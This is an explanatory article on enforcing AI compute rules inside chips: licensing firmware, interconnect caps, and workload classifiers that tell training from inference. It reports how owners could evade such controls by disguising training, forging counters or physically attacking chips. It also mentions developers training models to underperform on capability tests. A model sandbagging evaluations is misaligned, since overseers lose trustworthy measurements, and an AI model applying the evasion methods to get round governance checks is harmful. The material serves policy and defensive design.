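# Enforcing AI compute rules inside the chip instead of reporting how it is used

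## What it means for a chip to enforce a rule without reporting

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware it runs on. Training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and a government can find, count and restrict these chips far more easily than it can restrict data or algorithms. So far, government rules about how people use the chips have depended on somebody reporting that use. Some engineers and policy researchers have proposed that the chip itself block or slow forbidden uses, without sending anyone a record of how it is used.

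A government that wants to control every AI training run above a certain size can require the companies that rent out chips to watch for such runs and report them. The United States took this approach in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the order required AI developers to report runs above a threshold and American cloud companies to report such runs by their foreign customers. Alternatively, the government can require chips that exchange data at full speed only within a small group. If a customer gathers enough of these chips for a forbidden run, the run will be very slow, but the government will receive no report and won't learn of the attempt.

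In usage reporting, the chip, its operator or a cloud provider tells a vendor or an authority how someone uses the compute. In local enforcement, the chip applies the rule itself without reporting, for example by having slow links to other chips. Local enforcement gives the customer more privacy but leaves the government with less evidence that the rule works.

### Accelerators, clusters and signed software

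An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit). A cluster is a large group of accelerators working on one job, and the links that carry data between them are called the interconnect. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests.

Training a large model requires far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. The model has too many weights for the memory of one accelerator, so each chip holds a piece, and the chips must exchange results throughout the training run. Limiting this bandwidth can therefore severely slow a large training run while barely affecting much other work.

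Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center accelerator, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 320 H100s a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 3,200. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, so they need more chips or more time.

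A rule inside a chip usually sits in its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Fuses and public-key signatures together stop the owner from replacing the firmware with a version that lacks the rule. Fuses are microscopic elements that the manufacturer can burn once to write a value into the chip permanently. A public-key signature uses a pair of matching keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

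Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with altered firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware with its private key and burns the public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into the chip's fuses. When the chip powers on, a small unchangeable program checks the firmware's signature and halts if the check fails. If an owner edits the firmware to remove a limit, the chip will not start. However, firmware that the manufacturer signed before the rule existed still carries a valid signature, so secure boot alone would still accept it. Shavit notes that accelerators may therefore need anti-rollback protection, which rejects firmware versions older than a stored minimum.

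Attestation uses signatures in the opposite direction. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and an outsider checks that statement. CNAS gives everyday examples of both directions. On-chip mechanisms in iPhones block the installation of unauthorized applications, and this happens entirely inside the device. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, which requires the chips to send a message out.

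### Compute thresholds and who does the counting

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law treats a model or its developer differently. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The European Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

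California set its threshold ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers foundation models (models with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the bill's text, reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a model can cross the threshold long after its first training ends. The test also depends on the company's plans, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

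Neither provision requires the hardware to measure compute. Developers report the figures themselves, and Ansari finds the same reliance on self-reporting in the EU, in Britain's voluntary arrangements and in the 2023 US executive order, which the White House revoked in January 2025. None of the three set up an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate, that a company disclosed every relevant run, or that nobody stayed under the threshold by splitting a run between providers. California's legislators evidently saw the problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, partly so that parties other than the developer can verify them.

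A rule that relies on developers' own reports is a manageable bookkeeping duty for honest developers but is weak against dishonest ones. Hardware can either make the reports checkable or physically enforce the limit, so that the rule no longer depends on reports.

### What leaves the chip

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. This is sensible for a regulator choosing tools, but it doesn't show how much information the chip's owner gives away. For example, Ansari classes on-chip metering as monitoring, but one metering design counts down a usage allowance inside the chip, and the count never has to leave it. Sorting the designs by what they send out shows this difference.

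At one end of the range, the chip sends out no information about its use. The maker fixes a limit in fuses or wiring, for example by giving each accelerator fast links only to a set group of neighbors, and the limit holds for the life of the hardware without any messages to or from the chip. Shavit suggests in a footnote that schools and small laboratories might avoid monitoring if their chips' interconnect could not support a large run. The footnote does not explain how an inspector would later confirm the wiring, which is the weak point of this kind of limit because a working one and a broken one look the same from outside.

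Chips that run only with a signed license send out a little more data. In the design of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a circuit on the chip generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer returns a license that works only for that number. The number carries no information about the workload, but the pattern of requests may. If each license lasts a month, the authorizer learns only that someone wants the chip to keep running. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a variant in which the chip uses up its license as it computes. The authorizer can then estimate roughly how much work the chip has done from how often the owner renews licenses of the same size.

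The next category is signed statements about a chip's configuration, which cover the firmware it runs, the limit in force and the other chips it connects to. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between accelerators, which could prove to an outsider how a cluster is put together and cap the number of chips in it. Location checks also belong in this category. A server sends the chip a short signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away, and the exchange discloses nothing about what the chip is computing.

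Continuous telemetry, at the far end, is a stream of measurements that the device sends out while it runs. An observer can use this data to learn about a customer's workload without seeing the customer's code. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using indicators such as power draw, network bandwidth and how busy the chips were. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their workloads.

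To enforce a rule locally, a chip must block or slow the forbidden use and send out no record of use. A permanent cap meets both requirements, but telemetry fails the second. A license scheme qualifies if the request contains little beyond the chip's identity and a nonce, and if renewal does not depend on what the owner discloses. A scheme can easily fail that last condition. For example, CNAS's January 2024 report would also use licenses against users who refuse to take part in a legally required verification process, which would make the licenses a way to enforce a reporting duty.

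An attestation is a signed statement, which blocks nothing by itself. Combined with a cap, it lets an outsider confirm that the cap is in force without learning anything about the work, and the combination still counts as local enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss signed statements about how much compute a developer used, on which data and with which training techniques. Those are usage reports, even if the cryptography protects the model and the data.

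These borderline cases matter because most serious designs fall among them. A regulator who gets no signal has little reason to trust the cap, so designers add a license or an attestation, and each addition discloses something. The two approaches also use much of the same hardware. CNAS sketches a single security module that would block a chip that lacks valid firmware or a current license. The firmware it allows to run could both enforce limits on use and attest to what the chip is running. A later firmware version or a new license condition could then turn enforcement without reporting into reporting on the same chip, so the owner's privacy depends on what the holder of the signing keys chooses to sign. A cap set in fuses needs no key holder after the sale, but nobody can loosen it.

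### Where the proposals came from

The idea grew out of a plan for auditing. In Shavit's 2023 paper, firmware briefly freezes an accelerator at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash, a short value that in practice only that exact copy will match. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run. Later, an inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and has the developer account for them, through a procedure meant to keep the data and the model confidential. The scheme does not stop a forbidden run, but the developer cannot expect to hide one. It is a delayed form of usage reporting, because the hashes are stored for an inspector to read, even though they may stay on the chip for months first.

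Shavit estimated that, with ten million chips in the world, a 90 percent chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP training run within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip checks a year. This would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The scheme includes physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat both its signed firmware and its attestation, though this usually causes damage that an inspector could find. The same attack would work on a chip that enforces a cap, but if the cap is meant to replace inspections, no inspector would be there to find the damage.

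*Secure, Governable Chips* shifted the emphasis in January 2024 from recording how chips are used toward restricting their use. CNAS (2024) presented the paper, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, as introducing a new concept, "on-chip governance". Alongside verification, it proposed operating licenses that a manufacturer or regulator renews periodically. It acknowledged that the security features on commercial chips do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

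A RAND working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, published the same year, pointed out, according to Ansari, that the H100 already has counters for operations, link traffic and power, and that designers could add limits set by a license. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against an adversary, because the counters exist for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

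Much of the motive came from export controls. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them. A chipmaker might win back foreign customers by selling chips with built-in limits. In April 2024 *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* argued that a firmware update could bring a minimal licensing scheme to existing chips with the right security features within a year. Two years later Ansari still considered on-chip metering to be at the research and development stage, and cited an earlier assessment that had found no working prototypes.

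CNAS's December 2024 working paper advised policymakers to look for mechanisms they could implement immediately, such as a check on which country a chip is in. In late 2026, the measures closest to becoming law, including the Chip Security Act in the US Congress, also concern verifying location, and none of them requires a chip to enforce rules on its own workload.

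## Which rules a single chip can enforce on its own

A location check needs a signal from outside the chip. Many of the workload rules that governments care about also depend on facts a chip cannot measure, even though the work happens on the chip itself. To enforce those rules locally, the chip has to rely on something measurable that usually accompanies the forbidden use.

### What a chip can measure

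A chip can count its own clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace its circuits) and the work it does. The H100's existing counters also cover instructions and memory accesses, according to Ansari, and measure traffic separately for NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its server. If neighboring chips hold secret keys, a chip can identify the ones directly connected to it by sending each one a nonce (a number used only once) to sign. It can also compare its firmware version with a stored minimum and check whether a message carries a valid signature.

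These measurements are useful for enforcement only if the owner cannot alter them. Current GPUs do not meet this condition, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. The H100 has no sealed log of its use, and someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

Even perfect counters would not give a chip the date. A cycle counter measures time only while the chip is running. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, 30 days of continuous work is about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles, but the chip will reach that count later if the owner switches it off at night. The chip can therefore enforce a license for a certain number of cycles but not one that expires on March 31. To enforce an expiry date, it needs a signed message with the current date, or a protected clock that keeps running when the main power is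 off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and secure power sources as possible components.

A chip doesn't measure its location either, and the instructions and data it receives don't identify who sent them. A customer could identify itself with a secret key, but this proves only that somebody has the key. The customer could lend the key to another company or run that company's job itself.

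The purpose of a job is even harder to determine. A model that answers a question about a virus does the same kind of arithmetic for a vaccine developer as for someone planning an attack. Finally, although a chip can count the data it exchanges with its neighbors, it cannot measure the work that other chips have done on the same model, perhaps in another building or an earlier month.

### The limits of a monitor

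There is a general result about which rules a monitor can enforce, which the computer scientist Fred Schneider published in *Enforceable Security Policies* in 2000. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps as they happen and stop the program if the next step would break a rule. Most enforcement mechanisms in hardware and operating systems are of this type. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

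1. The rule judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Let P(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the rule. The second condition is that if P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The third is that if P(σ) is false, then for some number *i*, P is already false for the first *i* steps of σ. Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property. The term means only that some definite "bad thing" never happens, and it is unrelated to AI safety.

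One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this by stopping the program before it sends its first message after a file read, which would be the violation. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that every paying customer eventually receives service, because the service could still arrive however long the customer has waited, so the program never definitely breaks the rule. A ban on leaking secret information fails the first condition, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

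The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule instead limits the wait to a number of execution steps, halting the program does prevent the violation. A license with an end date is easier to enforce, because a chip with a trustworthy clock could stop working on that date.

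The monitor must also receive every relevant event, and the program must be unable to interfere with the monitor. This is hard to ensure on a chip, because the person with a motive to interfere may own the hardware.

Whether a rule meets Schneider's conditions depends on which events the monitor can observe. For example, a rule might limit the training of any one model to 10^26 operations. A monitor that could watch every chip involved could enforce this limit, because the total passes 10^26 at a definite operation. A monitor on one chip cannot tell when that happens.

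Enforcing a ban on dangerous models requires knowing how a model would respond to prompts that nobody has given it yet. As with leaked secrets, this depends on possible runs, not only the observed ones, so a monitor cannot establish it by watching more chips.

### Ten rules

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI. Five include limits on the bandwidth or latency of chips' connections, four include kill switches, three include licenses enforced by firmware, and two include limits on the chip's speed or numerical precision. A chip can apply all of these using its own measurements except the kill switches, which need a command from outside.

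The table below applies Schneider's reasoning to ten possible rules. "The chip alone" means the chip can detect and stop a violation using only its own measurements, even if someone else chose the limit or signed the license.

| Rule | What decides whether a use breaks it | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | Operations per clock cycle, and the clock speed | The chip alone |
| Link cap | Data sent over each link per clock cycle | The chip alone |
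| Usage allowance | Operations so far, compared with the licensed number | The chip alone |
| Approved firmware only | The firmware's signature and version number | The chip alone |
| Peer list (data exchange only with listed chips) | The identity of each directly connected chip | The chip alone, for direct neighbors |
| Limit on a model's total training compute | Operations on every chip that worked on the model | The chip with help from other chips |
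| No use in a given country | Distance from servers at known locations | The chip with help from those servers |
| No training | Whether the work produces new weights that somebody keeps | Not enforceable exactly |
| No use by a given firm | Who controls the job | Not enforceable |
| No dangerous model | How the model would respond to any prompt | Not enforceable |

The peer list restricts only direct neighbors, because an approved neighbor could pass data on to a chip that is not on the list. The chip can enforce the list only if each neighbor also holds a key and answers the chip's challenge.

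To enforce a limit on total training compute, chips would have to authenticate each other and combine their records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protected processor beside each AI chip for this purpose. A group of these processors could prove that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number. The same hardware could stop a chip that fails to prove it is near a trusted landmark.

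Petrie and colleagues also suggest a version of the ban on dangerous models. Their chips would require regular tests of a model's capabilities during training and would stop the training if the model scored above a threshold. The hardware can check this score, which stands in for a judgment of whether the model is dangerous. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and they consider preventing this a very difficult open problem.

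Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how to check a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough. The evidence would come from many experiments, and verifying it might require outsiders to rerun parts of the training or inspectors to read the developer's code, neither of which a chip can do using only its own counters.

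### One chip's share of a large run

The limit on total training compute is the rule closest to existing law, and some arithmetic shows how little of a large run takes place on any one chip. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of it for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. It performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 such chips, each doing about 0.003 percent of the work. One chip would need almost 8,000 years to do the whole run, so a rule limiting each chip to 10^26 operations would never stop anyone. Frontier training typically uses more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and 100,000 would finish the run in about 29 days at the same utilization.

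Suppose another chip spends the same 90 days answering customers' requests, also at 40 percent of its peak speed. Its operation counter also reaches 3 × 10^21. The type of operation doesn't distinguish inference from training either, because both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues cite measurements showing that it accounts for over 90 percent of floating-point operations in large language models.

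A regulator could divide the limit among the chips, but this limits the total only if something else limits the number of chips in the run. Schneider's paper gives some support to dividing the limit, since several monitors working together enforce the combination of their separate rules. If 32,000 chips each stop at 3 × 10^21 operations, together they cannot exceed about 10^26, but a developer with 64,000 chips could do twice as much. Individual allowances also restrict lawful work by the same amount as training, so the rule would stop the inference chip after 90 days.

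### Telling training from inference

Training leaves some traces on each chip. During inference, the chip performs a forward pass, in which the model turns input data into an output. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. If a chip could reliably recognize these additional steps, it might be able to block training and allow inference.

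*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model on it, and Rahman and Tajdari believe no disguise can remove the extra energy this uses. However, a chip's counters do not measure how much text it has processed, and an inference chip that processes three times as much text as a training chip can do the same number of operations.

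The optimizer update is more distinctive. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) expect memory speed to limit this step, which makes it electrically quieter than the rest of training. Its pattern in the current a GPU draws was the clearest sign of training in their recordings.

The workload classifiers that Ansari cites were trained on undisguised jobs, such as those in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022). Its dataset contains 3,430 labeled jobs that ran ten well-known types of neural network on a computing cluster, with records of processor and memory use over time.

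Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised jobs in June 2026. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Of these jobs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, labeled 98.2 percent of the data correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the non-training work as training.

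About half of the training jobs used a disguise. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and retrained the classifier on them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family at a time and checked whether a classifier trained on the others still detected it. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier. When the person disguising the job knew how the classifier worked, the detection rate ranged from 43 to 87 percent. Training spread across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or better, although the largest machines tested had only eight GPUs.

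Rahman and Tajdari call the case where the evader knows the classifier a disaster scenario, comparable to stealing it from the regulator. Local enforcement could make this the normal case, because every owner would have a copy of the classifier inside the chip. Even if the maker encrypted it, the owner could run test jobs and see which ones the chip stopped. In the study, some disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier reduced detection to as little as 6 percent until Rahman and Tajdari retrained it. A chip in a customer's building would need a firmware update to get the retrained classifier.

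False alarms also do more harm when the chip acts on its own. A cloud provider that receives an alarm can ask the customer for an explanation, but if the chip halts itself, the customer loses the work before anyone has looked into the alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag almost 1,000 chips in a group of 32,000 doing lawful inference. A less sensitive classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more training.

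All of these results depend on genuine measurements, but a dishonest operator could forge the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected counters, protected classifier software and an authenticated channel to the regulator. A chip that enforces the rule internally needs the first two but not the channel.

Gargiulo and Kulp measure current with a probe around the GPU's power cables, which avoids relying on counters that can be forged. They recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then added 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four kinds of disguise, even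 when it was trained without examples of that kind. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a rule that checks for the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

This is good evidence that the electrical signal carries the information, at least on one GPU. But someone has to install the probe, protect it and read its output, so it is a tool for inspectors. To enforce rules on its own, a chip would need a comparable sensor inside it.

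### Why a proxy errs in both directions

A proxy rule forbids something measurable in place of what the regulator wants to prevent. In the simplest case, the proxy is stricter than the original rule, so it blocks every forbidden use and some lawful ones. Schneider points out that any stricter rule also enforces the original one, and the extreme case is a rule that forbids everything. In practice, most proxies for training only partly overlap with the forbidden uses, so they block some lawful work and miss some violations.

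The clearest demonstration is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). He tested two classifiers released by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings of an H200, some of which included training run secretly alongside inference on the same GPU. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training detected all three hidden runs, but it also labeled 100 percent of one kind of lawful inference as training. The other, trained only on ordinary jobs, wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of that lawful inference but missed one of the hidden runs entirely.

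The lawful work in question was prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, whereas decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer, is limited by memory bandwidth. A classifier can therefore mistake prefill for training. A chip that relied on the stricter classifier could stop whenever a customer submitted a long document.

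Kimpson's equipment had a different sampling rate and different filtering from the equipment used to develop the classifiers. He also tested only one small model on one GPU. The classifiers might be more accurate under the original conditions. Still, a chip sold around the world will run many jobs that its designers never recorded, and Kimpson found nothing in either classifier that a user could have used to predict which kind of error it would make.

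He also tested the opposite approach, in which a monitor learns only the permitted work and flags everything else. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But its alarms show only that the work is undeclared. When the GPU ran harmless non-AI jobs that nobody had declared, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. It also raised alarms during a run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. A chip could use this method to enforce a list of approved jobs, but its owner could no longer run anything new.

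The method can also fail without warning. If the operator secretly runs training while the inspector records the permitted work, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and won't flag it later. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with work that it should flag. If the chip sends no reports, an outsider would have to visit it to run this test.

Simple counters have the same two kinds of error. Suppose a regulator limits each chip to 10^20 operations per quarter to prevent a 10^26 FLOP run. A developer would need a million chips to complete the run in one quarter, which may be a strong deterrent. But an ordinary inference chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed would use up its allowance in about three days. Raising the allowance would help the inference customer, but it would also reduce the number of chips the developer needs by the same factor.

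Some violations are also too small for any reasonable counter to detect. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning, so a model that has already taken 9.9 × 10^25 operations needs only 10^24 more to reach it. About 320 chips could do this in 90 days. On each chip, the work would look the same as lawfully fine-tuning a smaller model, because its significance depends on the model's earlier training.

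A legislature could avoid the mismatch by making the proxy the law, for example by banning the sale of chips with links above a certain speed. The chip could then enforce the law exactly. But the uses that were lawful before, and that the proxy would have blocked by mistake, would still be blocked, and users would need permission from someone outside the chip to resume them.

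## Designs that require a signed license to run

In offline licensing, an accelerator needs a signed license from an outside party to run, but not a permanent network connection. It works until it has used up the allowance in its current license, then stops until its owner supplies another. CNAS and RAND both described the idea in January 2024. A few months later, Petrie (2024) worked out the details of a minimal firmware version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

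### How the firmware version works

Petrie's license is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity number of the one chip that may use them, and a license number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example permits 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. At power-on, secure boot checks the firmware's signature and version. The regulator's public key is part of this firmware, so an owner who swapped in a different key would break the chipmaker's signature.
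2. The firmware searches the chip's permanent memory for a license. Ideally, the owner can store several there in advance.
3. The firmware checks that the license names this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is plausible (a negative number would fail) and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
4. If the license passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
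5. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass.
6. At zero, the chip halts and searches for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computation until the owner provides one.

The chip has to record the license number before it starts work. Otherwise the owner could cut the power just before the meter reached zero and load the same license again.

The allowance is measured in clock cycles because a chip has no trustworthy source for the date, and it does no forbidden work while switched off. Petrie chose cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track running time, which is simple to write into a regulation. Chips also tend to have several internal clocks, so if an owner tampers with one, the chip can detect that the readings disagree and cancel the rest of the allowance.

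Cycles measure work only roughly, because a chip waiting for data can use up cycles without doing useful arithmetic. According to O'Gara and colleagues, RAND's paper lists closer measures, including energy, multiplications and the amount of data moved to and from memory. Petrie didn't need that precision, since his license only switches a chip on or off.

### How the chip avoids accepting a license twice

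Anyone can copy a license file, so the chip needs a reliable record of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is not good enough, because an owner could copy its contents before loading a license, use up the allowance, and then restore the old contents. Having the chip sign the record would not help, because the restored record would carry a genuine signature.

Petrie's preferred solution is to record used licenses in fuses, which the chip can burn but nobody can restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license burns one bit, 100 bits would last eight years with monthly licenses but little more than three months with daily ones. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features the design needs, but they do not show how much fuse space is left.

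Restarts make the shortage worse. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so each restart uses up another license. Saving the allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. A chip that restarts once a week would use up 100 bits in under two years, even if each license lasted a month.

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a variant that stores no record. At each start, the chip generates a nonce, which the owner forwards to the regulator to sign. This removes the limit on the number of licenses, but the chip can no longer restart without the regulator's help.

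### A 30-day license, with numbers

Suppose a data center has a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and receives licenses that each allow 30 days of continuous work, or about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles. The chip loads license number 12 on March 1. On March 11 a technician switches off the server to replace a fan, and the chip loses the 2.6 × 10^15 cycles left on the license. When the server comes back on, the chip rejects license 12 because it has already recorded that number. It loads license 13, which the operator had stored in advance, and can run until April 10.

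To renew, the operator sends the chip's identity number to the regulator by email or through a website. The regulator checks that the operator is still entitled to use the chip and signs license 14. If the data center has no internet connection, the operator can bring the file in on a memory stick. Nvidia already distributes some software licenses this way. Customers whose license server is offline download the licenses from Nvidia's website and upload them to the server by hand.

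If the regulator refuses to renew on April 1, the chip keeps running until April 10, because the regulator cannot cancel a license that the chip has loaded. If the operator had already stored license 14, the chip would run until May 10.

This delay is serious for a large cluster. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 32,000 chips about 90 days. If each chip had just loaded a 30-day license and stored another, the cluster could complete two-thirds of the run after the regulator refused to issue more. With one-day licenses and none stored, it could complete only about 1 percent, but the chips would soon run out of fuse bits.

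To prevent hoarding of licenses, Petrie proposes that the chip attest that it has used its earlier licenses before the regulator issues more. A regulator who wants to be able to stop chips quickly would do better with small allowances and the variant that needs a fresh signature at every start.

### Slowing the chip instead of stopping it

In O'Gara and colleagues' summary, RAND's version has three parts: the license, a meter, and a "throttling action" that takes effect when no valid license is present. This action could restrict a single capability, such as memory transfers, instead of halting the chip completely. Ansari cites RAND's example of a GPU that drops to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expires. He compares this to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for paying customers.

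A limit of 1 percent would still make a large training run impractical. The 32,000 chips would do the work of 320, and a 90-day run would take almost 25 years. The machine would still respond, so an administrator could diagnose the problem, load a new license and perhaps save the unfinished work, depending on which functions the chip slows. However, the chip must enforce the limit while running the owner's programs, which gives an attacker more ways to try to defeat it than a chip that does nothing would.

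Commercial licensing can be more lenient. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several users, lets an unlicensed virtual GPU run at full capacity for 20 minutes before reducing its performance, so that honest customers aren't affected if the license server fails briefly. On a chip meant to stop an uncooperative owner, a similar grace period at every start would let the owner avoid the restriction by repeatedly restarting the chip.

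### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's firmware design relies on a few components, including the signature check, the meter and the halting mechanism, and an attacker who defeats any one of them can use the chip without a license. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip, each of which checks its own licenses.

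Each block controls a simple, essential function of the chip. One block might perform additions, and another might direct data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. The block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid license arrives and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's results become wrong. Petrie chose this approach because it doesn't require a shutdown command, which nobody can reliably send to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

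The issuer signs each license for a random 128-bit nonce from the block. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10^-25, so the block needs no record of used licenses and no fuses. The public key for checking signatures is in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the circuit layout. Reading the key does not help an attacker forge a license.

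Checking a signature takes up most of the block. Petrie cites a compact circuit with about 9,000 logic gates, which at four transistors per gate comes to 36,000 transistors. The random number generator and other parts bring this to roughly 40,000. For 10,000 blocks the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie gives the same percentage for the chip's area, which is correct only if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. The figure also leaves out the wiring that collects nonces and delivers licenses. Still, even several times this area would be a small part of the chip. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout without slowing the chip may be harder, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate its physical design.

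The issuer must sign a separate license for each block, because every block has its own nonce. Petrie's calculation of the risk of a repeated nonce assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be ten times as many. The issuer would have to produce these signatures with private keys that it also needs to guard closely. Licenses that last longer would reduce the load but delay the effect of a refusal.

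Having many blocks makes physical attacks much harder. An attacker might disturb the supply voltage at the moment of a signature check, or cut and reconnect wires with a focused ion beam. Such attacks are unreliable, and someone who defeated 99 percent of 10,000 blocks would still have to defeat the other 100, each able to corrupt the chip's results. Petrie wants the design to resist a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He considers resisting a government that openly attacks its own chips a more ambitious goal.

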